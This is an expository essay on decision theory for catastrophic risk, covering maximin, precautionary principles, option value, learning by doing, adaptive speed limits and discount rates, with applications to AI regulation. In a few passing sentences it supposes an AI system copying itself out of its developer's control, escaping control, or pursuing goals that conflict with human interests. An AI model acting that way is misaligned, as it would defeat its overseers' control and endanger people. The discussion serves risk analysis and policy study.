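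The economist John Harsanyi (1975) made the classic objection to maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* In his example, someone in New York has two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The plane might crash, so maximin requires taking the bad job, however small the chance of a crash and however good the other job. A person who took maximin seriously could never cross a street. Harsanyi thought it "extremely irrational" to let an event control a decision regardless of how unlikely it is. He agreed that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable choices, but only when their expected utility is at or near the maximum.

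Defenders can answer that the risk of flying is well known, so the example does not meet Rawls's first condition. Harsanyi would not have accepted this answer because, as a Bayesian, he held that a rational person facing uncertainty should still choose by expected utility, using subjective probabilities where no others exist.

People can also give extra weight to bad outcomes when they know the probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) calls this attitude risk-avoidance and argues that it supports the precautionary principle better than aversion to unknown probabilities does. A government that knew the chance of danger was 5 percent might treat it as 10 percent, and would then pause. If it doubled a one-in-a-million chance, it would still proceed. Harsanyi's example does not count against this kind of caution, because doubling the tiny risk of a crash would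 not keep anyone in New York.

### Sunstein's search for a workable rule

Sunstein has spent two decades trying to preserve what is sensible in maximin. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposed a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle and a separate principle for irreversible harm. He defended the first on the grounds that people fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses and that sometimes there are no probabilities from which to calculate an expected value. Farber describes several versions of this principle. The mildest only requires regulators to consider very unlikely catastrophes. A stronger version adds a margin of safety, like an insurance policy, whose size depends on its cost. The strongest sometimes calls for eliminating the worst case. Sunstein warned from the start that doing so can cause more serious problems than it solves.

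Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, distinguishes pure uncertainty, in which nobody can say anything about the probabilities, from bounded uncertainty, in which people can give a range for them. Some decisions are easy even if the probabilities are unknown. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it. Decisions are hard when the ranges of possible costs and benefits overlap, as when both run from zero to $900 billion or more.

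In these cases, Sunstein finds three ways in which maximin can go wrong.

Precautions can cost too much. Imagine a society that faces 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and 20 very bad but lesser dangers, some of which are 90 percent likely. If it followed maximin, it would spend heavily on the possible catastrophes, and after dealing with even one of them, it might have nothing left for the likely dangers.

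A precaution can also prevent what Sunstein calls "miracles", or extraordinarily good outcomes. He thinks eliminating the worst cases of AI would sacrifice extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. In one of his examples, a new technology could either bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. Maximin favours a ban even though the possible loss is tiny compared with the possible gain.

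And a precaution can create new uncertain risks, like the disastrous pause in the example above.

Sunstein therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much society would lose by avoiding it. Regulators can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities, provided they can judge how much better or worse the outcomes are, not just rank them. In the original two-state example, pausing avoids an extra loss of 9,800 and gives up at most 900, so it looks reasonable. But this comparison cannot show which option to choose in the three-state version, where each option could lead to a catastrophe that the other avoids.

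He still considers strong protective measures reasonable when a catastrophe of unknown probability is possible and waiting to learn more would be unwise, and he includes AI among his examples. He writes "well, so be it" about the possibility that society ends up taking too many precautions.

### Legal scholars on AI

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the legal scholar Matthew Tokson (2024) applies maximin to AI. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to justify restrictions. Tokson replies that governments already regulate dangers they cannot measure precisely, including pandemics and climate change. He calls AI "a prime example" of a technology that suits a maximin approach. He also supports California's SB 1047, a bill that would have set basic safety requirements for developers of the most capable models. The governor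 vetoed it soon afterwards.

Tokson also relies on a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts put the chance of human extinction or something equally bad at 10 percent or more. If that estimate is good enough to use, he hardly needs maximin, because with the payoffs in the example, a 10 percent chance of danger already justifies a pause by expected value. If the estimate is not good enough, applying maximin means considering the worst results of regulation too. Tokson accepts that the lost benefits of AI could outweigh the harm prevented, but he does not consider whether regulation could itself lead to catastrophe. This omission matters little for safety requirements like those in SB 1047, but much more for a halt in one country.

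Farber cites runaway AI as an example of "deep uncertainty", in which nobody can reliably quantify the risk, but he considers maximin too blunt when precautions are expensive. He prefers α-maxmin, in which officials judge each option by a weighted average of its worst and best cases. The weight on the worst case, α, reflects how pessimistic they want to be. If the chance of danger in the two-state example is between 1 and 20 percent, proceeding has an expected value between −1,200 and 890, and pausing between 40 and 97. Under this rule, the government should pause if it gives the worst case more than about 39 percent of the weight.

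Farber likes this method because politicians and the public can understand the choice of α and argue about it, whereas technical models often hide such judgments. But choosing α can be as hard as choosing a probability. If the government knows nothing about the chance of danger and lets it range from 0 to 100 percent, it should pause when α is above 8.4 percent. That is the same threshold as for p, so α has taken the place of the missing probability.

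He also describes Robust Decision Making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. Analysts use a computer to test policies against hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, find the conditions under which each policy fails, and redesign it to handle those conditions. For AI, they might find that a national pause fails whenever rivals continue, and then test a pause that depends on rivals joining. This approach can improve the options before anyone chooses between them, but it covers only the futures the analysts thought to include.

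### The case for using rough probabilities

Alasdair Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, argues that policymakers cannot do without probabilities. He builds on the economist Milton Friedman's argument that people act as if they had assigned a probability to every event. Someone who claims to have no idea how likely a terrorist attack on the subway is, but still takes the train to work, must think the chance is small. Similarly, a government that pauses in the two-state example acts as if the chance of danger were above 8.4 percent, and one that proceeds acts as if it were lower.

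Another argument is that people who refuse to keep their probabilities consistent can lose money for certain. For example, someone might sell one ticket for $5 that pays $100 if the technology is dangerous, and another for $80 that pays $100 if it is benign. She collects $85 but must pay out $100 whatever happens. Critics reply that she could refuse to bet. Phillips-Robins answers that policymakers cannot refuse, because doing nothing is also a policy with consequences.

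Sunstein is not convinced, noting that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, but that this does not mean the dogs never face real uncertainty. He cites the philosopher Jon Elster, who observed that a political scientist could be made to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would act on it. Phillips-Robins replies that rules of thumb such as maximin are just as open to human bias as probability estimates, which people can improve as they learn. He adds that maximin gives little help in practice because no policy can completely rule out a terrible pandemic. The worst case is therefore the same for every policy, and only probabilities can show which policy makes it less likely.

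Sunstein is right that making a choice does not create evidence. But a rough probability can still be useful, because the government only needs to know whether the chance of danger is above the threshold, not whether it is 12 or 15 percent.

Tokson shows how to estimate the risk from AI by breaking it into the chance that people build AI that is generally more capable than humans, the chance that its goals conflict with human interests, and the chance that it then wipes humanity out. Each part has some relevant history. AI already outperforms people at many narrow tasks, existing systems have pursued goals their designers did not intend, and humans have driven many less capable species to extinction. Multiplying the three chances gives an estimate of the total risk, as long as each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

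The result is sensitive to the guesses. Chances of 50, 30 and 20 percent multiply to 3 percent, while chances of 80, 50 and 50 percent multiply to 20 percent. Reasonable people could defend either set, and the threshold of 8.4 percent lies between the two results. The estimate then narrows the disagreement without settling it, and the decision still depends on how much extra weight the government gives to the worst case.

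### Tiny chances of enormous harm

A problem with expected value is that even a minute chance of a harm can outweigh everything else if the harm is bad enough. Phillips-Robins compares a program to reduce air pollution, which would very probably save a few thousand lives, with research that has a tiny chance of preventing human extinction. The legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of extinction at no less than $600 trillion. At that figure, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth $600 million, and many other estimates are far higher.

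Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. It would let anyone block a project by suggesting that it might destroy the world, as a few scientists suggested about particle accelerators. It also makes decisions unstable. In the two-state example, a one-in-a-billion chance that pausing would cause a loss of 10 trillion lowers the expected value of pausing by 10,000, which is enough to reverse almost any decision. Someone else could then suggest that proceeding might cause an equally unlikely disaster.

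Treating every probability below some cut-off as zero can hide a large total risk. The US Supreme Court has sometimes allowed government agencies to ignore small and uncertain risks in this way. Suppose a regulator ignores any annual risk below one in a thousand, and a thousand laboratories each have a one-in-ten-thousand chance per year of starting a catastrophic pandemic. The regulator would ignore every laboratory, although their combined annual chance of starting one would be about 9.5 percent. Phillips-Robins proposes that agencies should not dismiss a risk only because it falls below an arbitrary line.

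A cut-off also conflicts with a series of choices that each seem reasonable. A 99.999 percent chance of saving a million lives is better than the certainty of saving one. A slightly smaller chance of saving vastly more people seems better still, and the same reasoning applies at each later step. If each step multiplies the chance of success by 0.99999, the chance falls to 1 percent after about 460,000 steps and to one in a million after about 1.4 million. Anyone who rejects the final gamble has to say that at some step a tiny drop in probability mattered more than an enormous increase in lives saved.

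Another option is to set a limit on how bad any outcome can be considered. Phillips-Robins thinks it implausible to treat extinction as infinitely bad, since people accept some risk of death in exchange for other things they value. But the choice then depends heavily on where the limit is. If the limit is low, a disaster that kills everyone may count as hardly worse than one that kills most people.

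Phillips-Robins puts more trust in scepticism about the estimates themselves. A claim that a policy will save ten lives may be plausible, while a claim that it will save billions suggests an error in the analysis. If a claim becomes ten times as large but only one-twentieth as credible, its expected value halves. Outlandish claims then don't dominate, even without a cut-off. But a real danger with no precedent may also seem outlandish until it is too late to act. He therefore wants agencies that rely on a tiny probability to explain plausibly how the harm would happen and why the policy would prevent it.

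Critics sometimes call concern about AI another case of fanaticism. The label fits an argument that rests on a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, but not the concern of people who put the chance at 10 percent, since nobody boarding a plane would ignore a 10 percent chance of death. To answer these people, critics need to show that the estimate is far too high or that the proposed precautions would not reduce the danger.

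## Irreversible steps and the value of waiting to learn

A government can often revisit its choice, although expected value, maximin and the other rules assume that it chooses only once. A government that holds a technology back this year can usually release it next year, when it may know more, but it may be unable to withdraw a technology it has already released. Economists use the term option value for the value of keeping a choice open when more information may arrive before the choice has to be made.

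### One example, three answers

Suppose a government must decide whether to deploy a new technology. Deploying it now pays 100 at once. After that, the technology has a 90 percent chance of being safe, which brings another 1,000, and a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, which costs 4,000. Nobody can withdraw it once it is in use. To keep the arithmetic simple, later gains and losses count as much as present ones. The expected value of deploying now is

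100 + 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 4,000 = 600

The result is positive, so the technology passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But suppose researchers will discover within a year whether it is dangerous, even if nobody uses it. A government that waits gives up the 100, then deploys the technology if it is safe and drops it if not. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, so the government should wait.

The answer changes if either of two assumptions does.

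| Situation | Deploy now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| No way back; the danger becomes known with time | 600 | 900 |
| No way back; only use reveals the danger | 600 | 500 |
| The government can undo deployment; the danger becomes known with time | 1,000 | 900 |

Irreversibility alone is not a reason to wait. If the danger can be discovered only by using the technology, a government that waits a year learns nothing. It then faces the same gamble without the early benefit of 100, so waiting is worth 500, which is less than deploying now.

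If the government can withdraw the technology before the large loss occurs, it can collect the 100, keep the 1,000 if the technology is safe and pull out if it is dangerous. Deploying is then worth 1,000. The prospect of learning is therefore a reason to wait only if the step is hard to reverse. The OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more as the three conditions for this kind of option value.

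The general rule for the first situation is simple. Call the immediate gain b, the later gain G, the later loss L and the chance of danger p. Deploying now is worth b + (1 − p)G − pL, and waiting is worth (1 − p)G. Waiting is better when

pL > b

The later gain G drops out of the comparison because a government that waits still gets it if the technology is safe. Even enormous long-run benefits from AI are therefore not a reason to reject a short delay, unless the delay would permanently prevent them. Benefits that people miss during the delay, such as treatments that come too late for some patients, belong in b.

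With a loss of 4,000 and an immediate gain of 100, waiting is better than deploying now whenever the chance of danger is above 2.5 percent. If the government had to choose between deploying now and never deploying, it should deploy at any chance below 22 percent. Between 2.5 and 22 percent, deploying now is better than never deploying, but waiting is better than both.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the answer will come soon enough and the research is likely enough to detect a danger. If the technology earns the 100 every year, the government should wait only if the answer will arrive within four years. If a year of testing would detect a dangerous technology only one time in four, waiting and deploying now are equally good, and if the chance of detection is any lower, deploying now is better.

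### The 1974 papers and what they claimed

Two 1974 papers established the value of waiting to learn before taking an irreversible step. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* studied decisions about whether to develop natural land. Claude Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. It proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will take irreversible steps too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

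Arrow and Fisher proposed correcting the mistake with an imaginary tax on development, which they called quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) later explained how to calculate it in *Quasi-Option Value*. It is the value of waiting when information will arrive, minus the value of waiting when it will not. In the example, that is 900 − 500 = 400. The government gives up 100 by waiting, so the net gain is 300.

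Confusing the two numbers makes the case for delay look stronger than it is. If the immediate gain were 500, the option value would still be 400, but deploying now would be worth 1,000 and waiting only 900. Arrow and Fisher accepted that an irreversible step can be justified. They wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way".

The economist Nicolas Treich (2000) connected this reasoning to the precautionary principle. *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution* describes precaution as a careful, temporary decision that people can revise as science advances. Treich complains that most methods of managing risk ignore such advances, citing the ozone layer. Governments signed the treaty on chlorofluorocarbons only in 1987, 13 years after the danger became known. Treich concedes that in 1974 a catastrophe seemed unlikely and the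 costs of cutting emissions would probably have far exceeded the expected benefits. But he objects that this comparison leaves out how slowly the damage reverses and how much scientists were about to learn. He does not calculate whether including these factors would have justified earlier cuts.

### Small trials

Whether we learn by waiting or by using a technology depends on the technology. Fisher and Hanemann contrast oil off the coast of California with wild plants that might contain medicines. Only drilling can show whether an oil field is worth exploiting, while biologists can study the plants without clearing the land. They thought that a separate research programme could usually uncover environmental harms, as with the plants.

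Even when people have to use a technology to learn about it, they may not need to use much of it. Suppose that deploying it at 5 percent of full scale would reveal the danger, and that all gains and losses are proportional to scale. The trial earns 5 at once. If the technology is safe, the government expands it and gets the full 1,000. If it is dangerous, society is left with a loss of 200. The expected value is

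5 + 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 200 = 885

This is much better than full deployment at 600 and almost as good as waiting for free information. But if even a small trial could cause the whole loss of 4,000, its value falls to 505, below that of full deployment. A trial of a medical chatbot in a few clinics fits the proportional case, but a trial of a system that might copy itself out of its developer's control does not, because the harm would not depend on how many people were using it.

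### The irreversible-harm principle

Sunstein turned option value into a legal rule, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. He argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators lack information about its size and likelihood, they should preserve the option to prevent it later. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes what society gives up by waiting as a premium for freezing the status quo and staying flexible while people gather information. He finds the idea implicit in the US National Environmental Policy Act.

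In the example, the premium is 100 and the option is worth 400. A regulator who knew neither figure exactly could still compare them roughly, which makes the principle more useful than a general instruction to be careful. The principle also gives the regulator a reason to use the delay for research, since a freeze without research is the case in the table's second row, where waiting is the worse choice.

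In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) separates option value from another reason people worry about permanent losses, which is that some things, such as a species or an ancient forest, are unique and money cannot replace them. This concern does not depend on learning. If everyone already knew that a project would wipe out a species, waiting would have no option value, yet many people would still oppose the project. Sunstein distinguishes both ideas from the trivial sense in which every loss is irreversible because time does not run backwards.

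Sunstein acknowledges that his objection to strong precautionary rules also applies to this principle, because regulation can cause irreversible harm too. A regulator then has to compare the future choices that regulating would keep open with those that not regulating would keep open, and knowing that a harm is irreversible is not enough to tell which are worth more.

### Why expecting to learn can justify doing less now

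The 1974 results cover all-or-nothing choices and benefits that rise in proportion to scale. Many real decisions are about how much of something to allow, and in those cases the prospect of learning more later can favor allowing either more or less now.

In 1980, the economist Larry Epstein found a general condition for whether expecting to learn more about a technology's danger should make society use less of it today. Let x be how much society uses now, and let J(x, p) be the best result it can still expect later if it then believes the chance of danger is p. The slope of J with respect to x measures how a little more use today changes society's later prospects. If that slope is a concave function of p, meaning that its graph bends downwards, society should use less today when it expects to learn more, and if the slope is convex, it should use more.

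Learning matters in this way because it spreads beliefs out. In the example, everyone now puts the chance of danger at 10 percent, but after the research they will put it at either 0 or 100 percent. A concave function has a lower average over spread-out values than at their mean. For an all-or-nothing choice, the difference in value between having deployed and not having deployed takes the place of the slope. This difference is zero at both 0 and 10 percent, because a government that had waited would then deploy anyway, but it is −4,000 at 100 percent. Its average after the research is therefore −400, so learning makes having already deployed look worse by 400, the same option value as before.

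In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) applied the condition to harms that build up, such as those from asbestos or carbon dioxide. They compared two societies that face the same risk from a useful but possibly toxic product, only one of which expects better science before its next decision. They asked whether that society should consume less of the product today.

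The answer depends on two features of v, the function that gives the value of later consumption. Absolute risk aversion measures how strongly people dislike a gamble. Absolute prudence measures how much more they save when their future becomes riskier. With primes marking the first, second and third derivatives of v, the formulas are

Risk aversion: A = −v″ ÷ v′

Prudence: P = −v‴ ÷ v″

Gollier and colleagues showed that expected learning justifies more prevention today only if people's prudence (P) is more than twice their risk aversion (A). Learning has two opposing effects. Better science will let people consume the product more safely later, so they expect to be better off and feel less need to cut back now. But their later consumption will also depend on findings they cannot predict, and prudent people prepare for that uncertainty by consuming less today. Prevention increases only if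 the second effect is stronger.

In the most common family of utility functions, a single number γ measures relative risk aversion. Then A = γ ÷ c and P = (γ + 1) ÷ c, where c is consumption, and the condition becomes γ < 1. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ ranging from 0.1 to 100, so the condition could easily fail. In their simulations with γ = 0.5, better information lowered the best level of current consumption from 10 to 4. The best level fell below 2 when they also ruled out reducing the accumulated stock faster than it decays naturally. With γ = 2 and no such restriction, better information raised the best level. Adding the restriction made the effect ambiguous, because irreversibility favoured consuming less now while people's attitude to risk favoured consuming more.

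Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that the prudence condition is sufficient but not necessary. Epstein proved that a concave slope leads to less use today, but a non-concave slope does not prove the opposite. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Gollier and colleagues asked when learning favours caution for every possible improvement in information, while Narain and colleagues point out that it may still favour caution in a particular case where the condition fails. A later version of their paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, finds that the case for holding back fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

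Prevention can be irreversible as well. The economist Charles Kolstad observed that a company that installs pollution controls cannot get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. Suppose a safeguard costs 300 and would prevent a loss of 4,000 that has a 10 percent chance of occurring. Buying it now has an expected benefit of 0.1 × 4,000 − 300 = 100. If researchers will settle the question before any harm can occur, waiting and buying it only if needed has an expected benefit of 0.1 × (4,000 − 300) = 370, so option value favours delaying the precaution in this case.

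For AI, the case for waiting applies to expensive and specialised measures, such as a large licensing agency built around one theory of the danger. It applies much less to reporting rules or safety research, which cost little and produce information. It also assumes that the harm won't occur before the research is done. If it might, a sunk cost of 300 is small compared with a loss that nobody can repair.

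### Acemoglu and Lensman on slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied option value to AI. In their model, every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses in many sectors, which they call a disaster. If this happens, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. They make the harm proportional to the technology's productivity, reasoning that a more capable system does more damage when people misuse it.

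Society learns about the risk only by waiting, and each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. In the main example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20 percent, and if one is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come has fallen to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent.

A sector should switch to the new technology once the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back after a disaster. The least dangerous sectors should therefore switch first, and adoption should speed up as confidence in the technology grows. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it after a disaster, with damage of one to five times their output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the old technology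 improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, but almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8 percent.

A technology that improves faster should, under some conditions, be adopted more slowly. Its potential damage grows along with its productivity. And when output is growing fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of the total. This result holds only if the damage after a disaster would exceed the technology's benefits, and only after some time has passed. Early on, faster improvement can increase adoption because the new technology overtakes the old one sooner.

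Companies in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. Taxes set separately for each sector would solve the problem, but a government would need a great deal of information to set them. A simpler policy would let low-risk sectors use the technology freely and ban it in high-risk ones until a later date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some version of this policy is always better than no regulation when companies bear less than the full damage.

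The figures of 40 and 60 years illustrate the model and are not forecasts, since nobody has measured the chance of a disaster or the damage it would do. Acemoglu and Lensman leave out any way of preventing misuse, and acknowledge that if regulation could prevent it, faster adoption might be best. They do not model rival countries. Most importantly, they assume that society learns at the same rate whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does.

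### Gans on learning by doing

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) reverses that last assumption. In its model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so the planner learns nothing without some adoption.

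Suppose that full adoption of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if AI is harmful, also does damage of 4 in each period. Without learning, the planner should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. If adoption in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, and the planner can then reverse the adoption, the threshold rises to 40 percent. At a 40 percent chance of harm, the planner expects to lose 0.6 in the first period, but the 60 percent chance that AI is harmless gives an expected benefit of 0.6 in the second, which offsets the loss.

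When adoption is irreversible, learning by doing leads optimists to adopt less at first and pessimists to adopt more. With the same numbers, a planner who puts the chance of harm at 20 percent would adopt AI fully if learning were impossible, but should start with about two-thirds of the economy if it is possible. A planner who puts the chance at 27 percent would reject AI without learning, but should start with a little under half of the economy with it. The table gives the effect on first-period adoption, compared with a planner who cannot learn.

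| | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Faster | Slower for optimists; faster for moderate pessimists |
| Learning by waiting | No change | Slower for optimists; no change for pessimists |

Gans thinks laboratory tests work best for products that behave the same way outside the laboratory, as many physical products do, and less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A trial might show that chatbots make it harder to assess students but miss the new ways of studying that develop over several years. He also recommends funding several AI designs, because discovering a harm is less useful if there is no safer design to switch to.

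Gans's argument is strongest for the harms he has in mind, such as job losses, misinformation and weaker computer security, which society can observe and respond to. In his model, the damage in the first period is limited and a second period always follows, but an unrecoverable accident would leave no second period. The model therefore supports releasing an ordinary AI product to find its faults, but gives little support for building a system that might escape control.

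### A speed limit for technology

Developers learn both from a technology's use and from the passage of time, and they often know more than regulators. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine these features in one model. A company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. It may learn both by scaling up and by waiting. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, which cannot tell what else the company knows. The company may also gain more than society does if the technology is good, or suffer less if it is bad.

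Koh and Sanguanmoo study a policy called an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology at each date if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information, then sets that level as the maximum. The company pays no tax or penalty below the maximum but may not exceed it. The regulator raises the maximum as good news arrives and holds it after bad news.

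They prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and however its interests differ from society's within the limits of the model. One half of the proof uses the case where the company knows nothing beyond what the regulator knows. The regulator could then do no better than choose the path itself, so no policy can guarantee more than that path would deliver.

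The harder half of the argument shows that the speed limit never leaves society worse off than the regulator's own plan would. A company that goes up to the limit is following that plan. If it stops short, society would want it to, because the company is more willing to take risks than society is, and any reason that persuades it to slow down would also persuade society. In the original example, suppose the company bears only a tenth of the possible loss. It would wait for the research only if it thought the chance of danger was above 25 percent, while society would want to wait at anything above 2.5 percent. At 10 percent the company would rush ahead if the limit didn't stop it. If it privately learns that the chance is 50 percent, it holds back, as society would want.

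They also prove that the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later, at least when the technology has a finite number of levels. Some other policies offer the same guarantee but reward the company for moving closer to the limit. A regulator would eventually want to remove the reward because, without it, a company with bad news would stop sooner. This matters because companies may ignore a rule they expect the regulator to change.

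The guarantee covers the worst case for what the company knows and wants, but the regulator still needs its own probability that the technology is dangerous to set the limit. Two regulators who disagree about that probability will set different limits. Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that the regulator can see how far the company has scaled and can enforce the limit. They model a single company, whereas a limit in one country would not bind a competitor in another. In an extension, they let safety work gradually make the technology less dangerous, and both results still hold.

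Koh and Sanguanmoo do not call for a limit now, and they leave open where governments should set such limits, who should decide, and how to monitor and enforce them. In 2023, an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to write shared safety rules. Koh and Sanguanmoo think in hindsight that this was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. The learning bears directly on option value, since a pause would have delayed it. The lack of significant harm is weaker evidence, because even the gamble in the original example turns out well nine times in ten.

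## Discounting: how much later harms count today

The examples of waiting and learning gave every gain and loss the same weight, whether it came this year or decades later. Governments seldom do that. They use a discount rate, the yearly rate at which the weight given to a later benefit or harm shrinks. At a rate r, a harm X that falls t years from now has a present value of

X ÷ (1 + r)^t

At a discount rate of 3 percent, losing $103 next year counts the same as losing $100 now. Over a century, the choice of rate can matter more than the size of the harm.

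### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually build the rate from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who worked out the theory behind it in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

The first term, δ, is pure time preference, the part of the discount rate that gives less weight to welfare only because it comes later. The variable g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly the benefit of extra money falls as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone with twice the income, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much.

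The rule follows from comparing the value of an extra dollar at different dates. The dollar adds c^(−η) to the welfare of someone who consumes c. If consumption grows at the rate g, this gain falls to e^(−ηgt) of its initial value after t years. Pure time preference multiplies it by a further e^(−δt). The product of the two factors is e^(−(δ + ηg)t), which is discounting at the rate δ + ηg.

Someone who thinks all generations matter equally can therefore still discount, because the ηg term only reflects the expectation that later people will be richer. If a slow disaster instead made people 1 percent poorer each year, with η at 2 and δ at 0.1 percent, the discount rate would be −1.9 percent, and a dollar lost later would count for more than a dollar lost now.

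The growth term also applies only to money. The UK Treasury long used a separate rate of 1.5 percent for health, 2 percentage points below its standard rate, on the grounds that a year of healthy life doesn't lose value as incomes rise. The economists Mark Freeman and Ben Groom describe this practice in *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), an independent report for the Treasury. They prefer to convert health into money, increase its monetary value as incomes rise and then discount as usual, which gives much the same result.

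### Stern and Nordhaus

The best-known dispute about these terms concerned climate change. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government called for deep, early cuts in emissions. *A Question of Balance* (2008), by the economist William Nordhaus, recommended modest cuts at first and steeper ones later. Much of the difference between these recommendations came from the discount rates the two men used.

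| | δ | η | g | r | Present value of a $1 trillion harm in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 billion |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | about 2% | about 5.5% | $4.7 billion |

The same harm is worth over 50 times as much today at Stern's rate as at Nordhaus's. Most of the gap between the rates comes from how much richer they expected later people to be and how much less they thought an extra dollar matters to a richer person. Pure time preference (δ) accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points, although people often describe the disagreement as being about whether future generations matter. If Nordhaus had adopted Stern's δ and kept everything else, his rate would have been 4.1 percent and the harm would have been worth $18 billion, still far below the $249 billion at Stern's rate.

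Stern chose his numbers mainly on ethical grounds. Nordhaus chose δ and η together so that his model would match the returns people earn on capital. He reasoned that a project to help later generations should return at least as much as an ordinary investment. At 5.5 percent a year, a dollar grows to about $211 in a century. A government that spends $10 billion to prevent a trillion-dollar loss a century away could instead invest the money at that rate and leave later generations about $2.1 trillion.

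This argument is valid, but it assumes that someone will keep the money invested for a hundred years and then spend it on the people who suffer the harm. No government runs such a fund. The argument also assumes that the investment and its owners will survive the harm, which is much more plausible for a flooded coastline than for extinction.

### Should welfare count for less because it comes later?

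The philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that, from an impartial point of view, the time at which people live cannot affect the value of their happiness. Ramsey agreed. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and left it out of his main calculations.

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. The delay doesn't seem to make the wound any less bad. Parfit also noted that at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths 500 years from now. At Nordhaus's δ of 1.5 percent, one death today would count as much as about 1,700 deaths 500 years from now. Parfit accepted that later effects are often less certain and later people often richer, but he thought analysts should allow for these facts directly,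 because neither depends on the date alone.

However, people do prefer to have good things sooner. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a review of experiments in which adults discounted later rewards by about 33 percent a year on average. Economy-wide models typically use about 5 percent. At 33 percent, $1,000 in ten years is worth $58 today. The experimental results vary enormously with the setting, and people seem more patient when surrounded by nature than by buildings. A larger difficulty is that the experiments measure how people treat their own later rewards, rather than later harms to others, such as injuries from broken glass left in a wood.

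The economist Tjalling Koopmans gave a mathematical reason for discounting in 1960. If the future never ends and every year counts equally, a world with one unit of welfare a year and a world with two both add up to infinity, so comparing totals doesn't rank the second higher. Koopmans studied rules for ranking endless futures that met several conditions, including that a tiny change in a future should not change its ranking sharply, and that two futures should keep their order if both start a year later. He proved that rules meeting his conditions must favour earlier welfare over later welfare.

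The proof is correct, but it doesn't establish how large the time preference should be. A δ of 0.001 percent would make the sums finite. A small yearly chance of extinction would also make them finite, without giving anyone's welfare less weight because of its date.

Kenneth Arrow was more worried about what equal treatment would demand of people alive today. If an investment will benefit every later generation, even by a little, an endless line of beneficiaries can justify almost any sacrifice by the first. A simple model gives a sense of the scale. Suppose investment earns a constant return R and growth depends only on saving. The best share of income to save is then

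s = (R − δ) ÷ (ηR)

The economist Partha Dasgupta criticised Stern by pointing out that, with a return of 4 percent, Stern's values for δ and η imply that people should save 97.5 percent of their income, which hardly anyone would accept. Raising δ to 1.5 percent lowers the share to about 63 percent, but leaving δ at 0.1 percent and raising η to 2 lowers it further, to about 49 percent. The result is therefore at least as strong a reason to reject Stern's η as to reject his δ. In models where technology also improves without extra saving, the required share is much smaller.

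Arrow concluded that people may give some priority to themselves and those close to them, and that a positive δ expresses this. Parfit preferred to say directly that no generation has to give up more than a certain amount. His version has an advantage for catastrophic risks because it limits how much people must save for their descendants without implying that they may build something that might kill those descendants. A high δ makes both saving little and building such a thing look acceptable.

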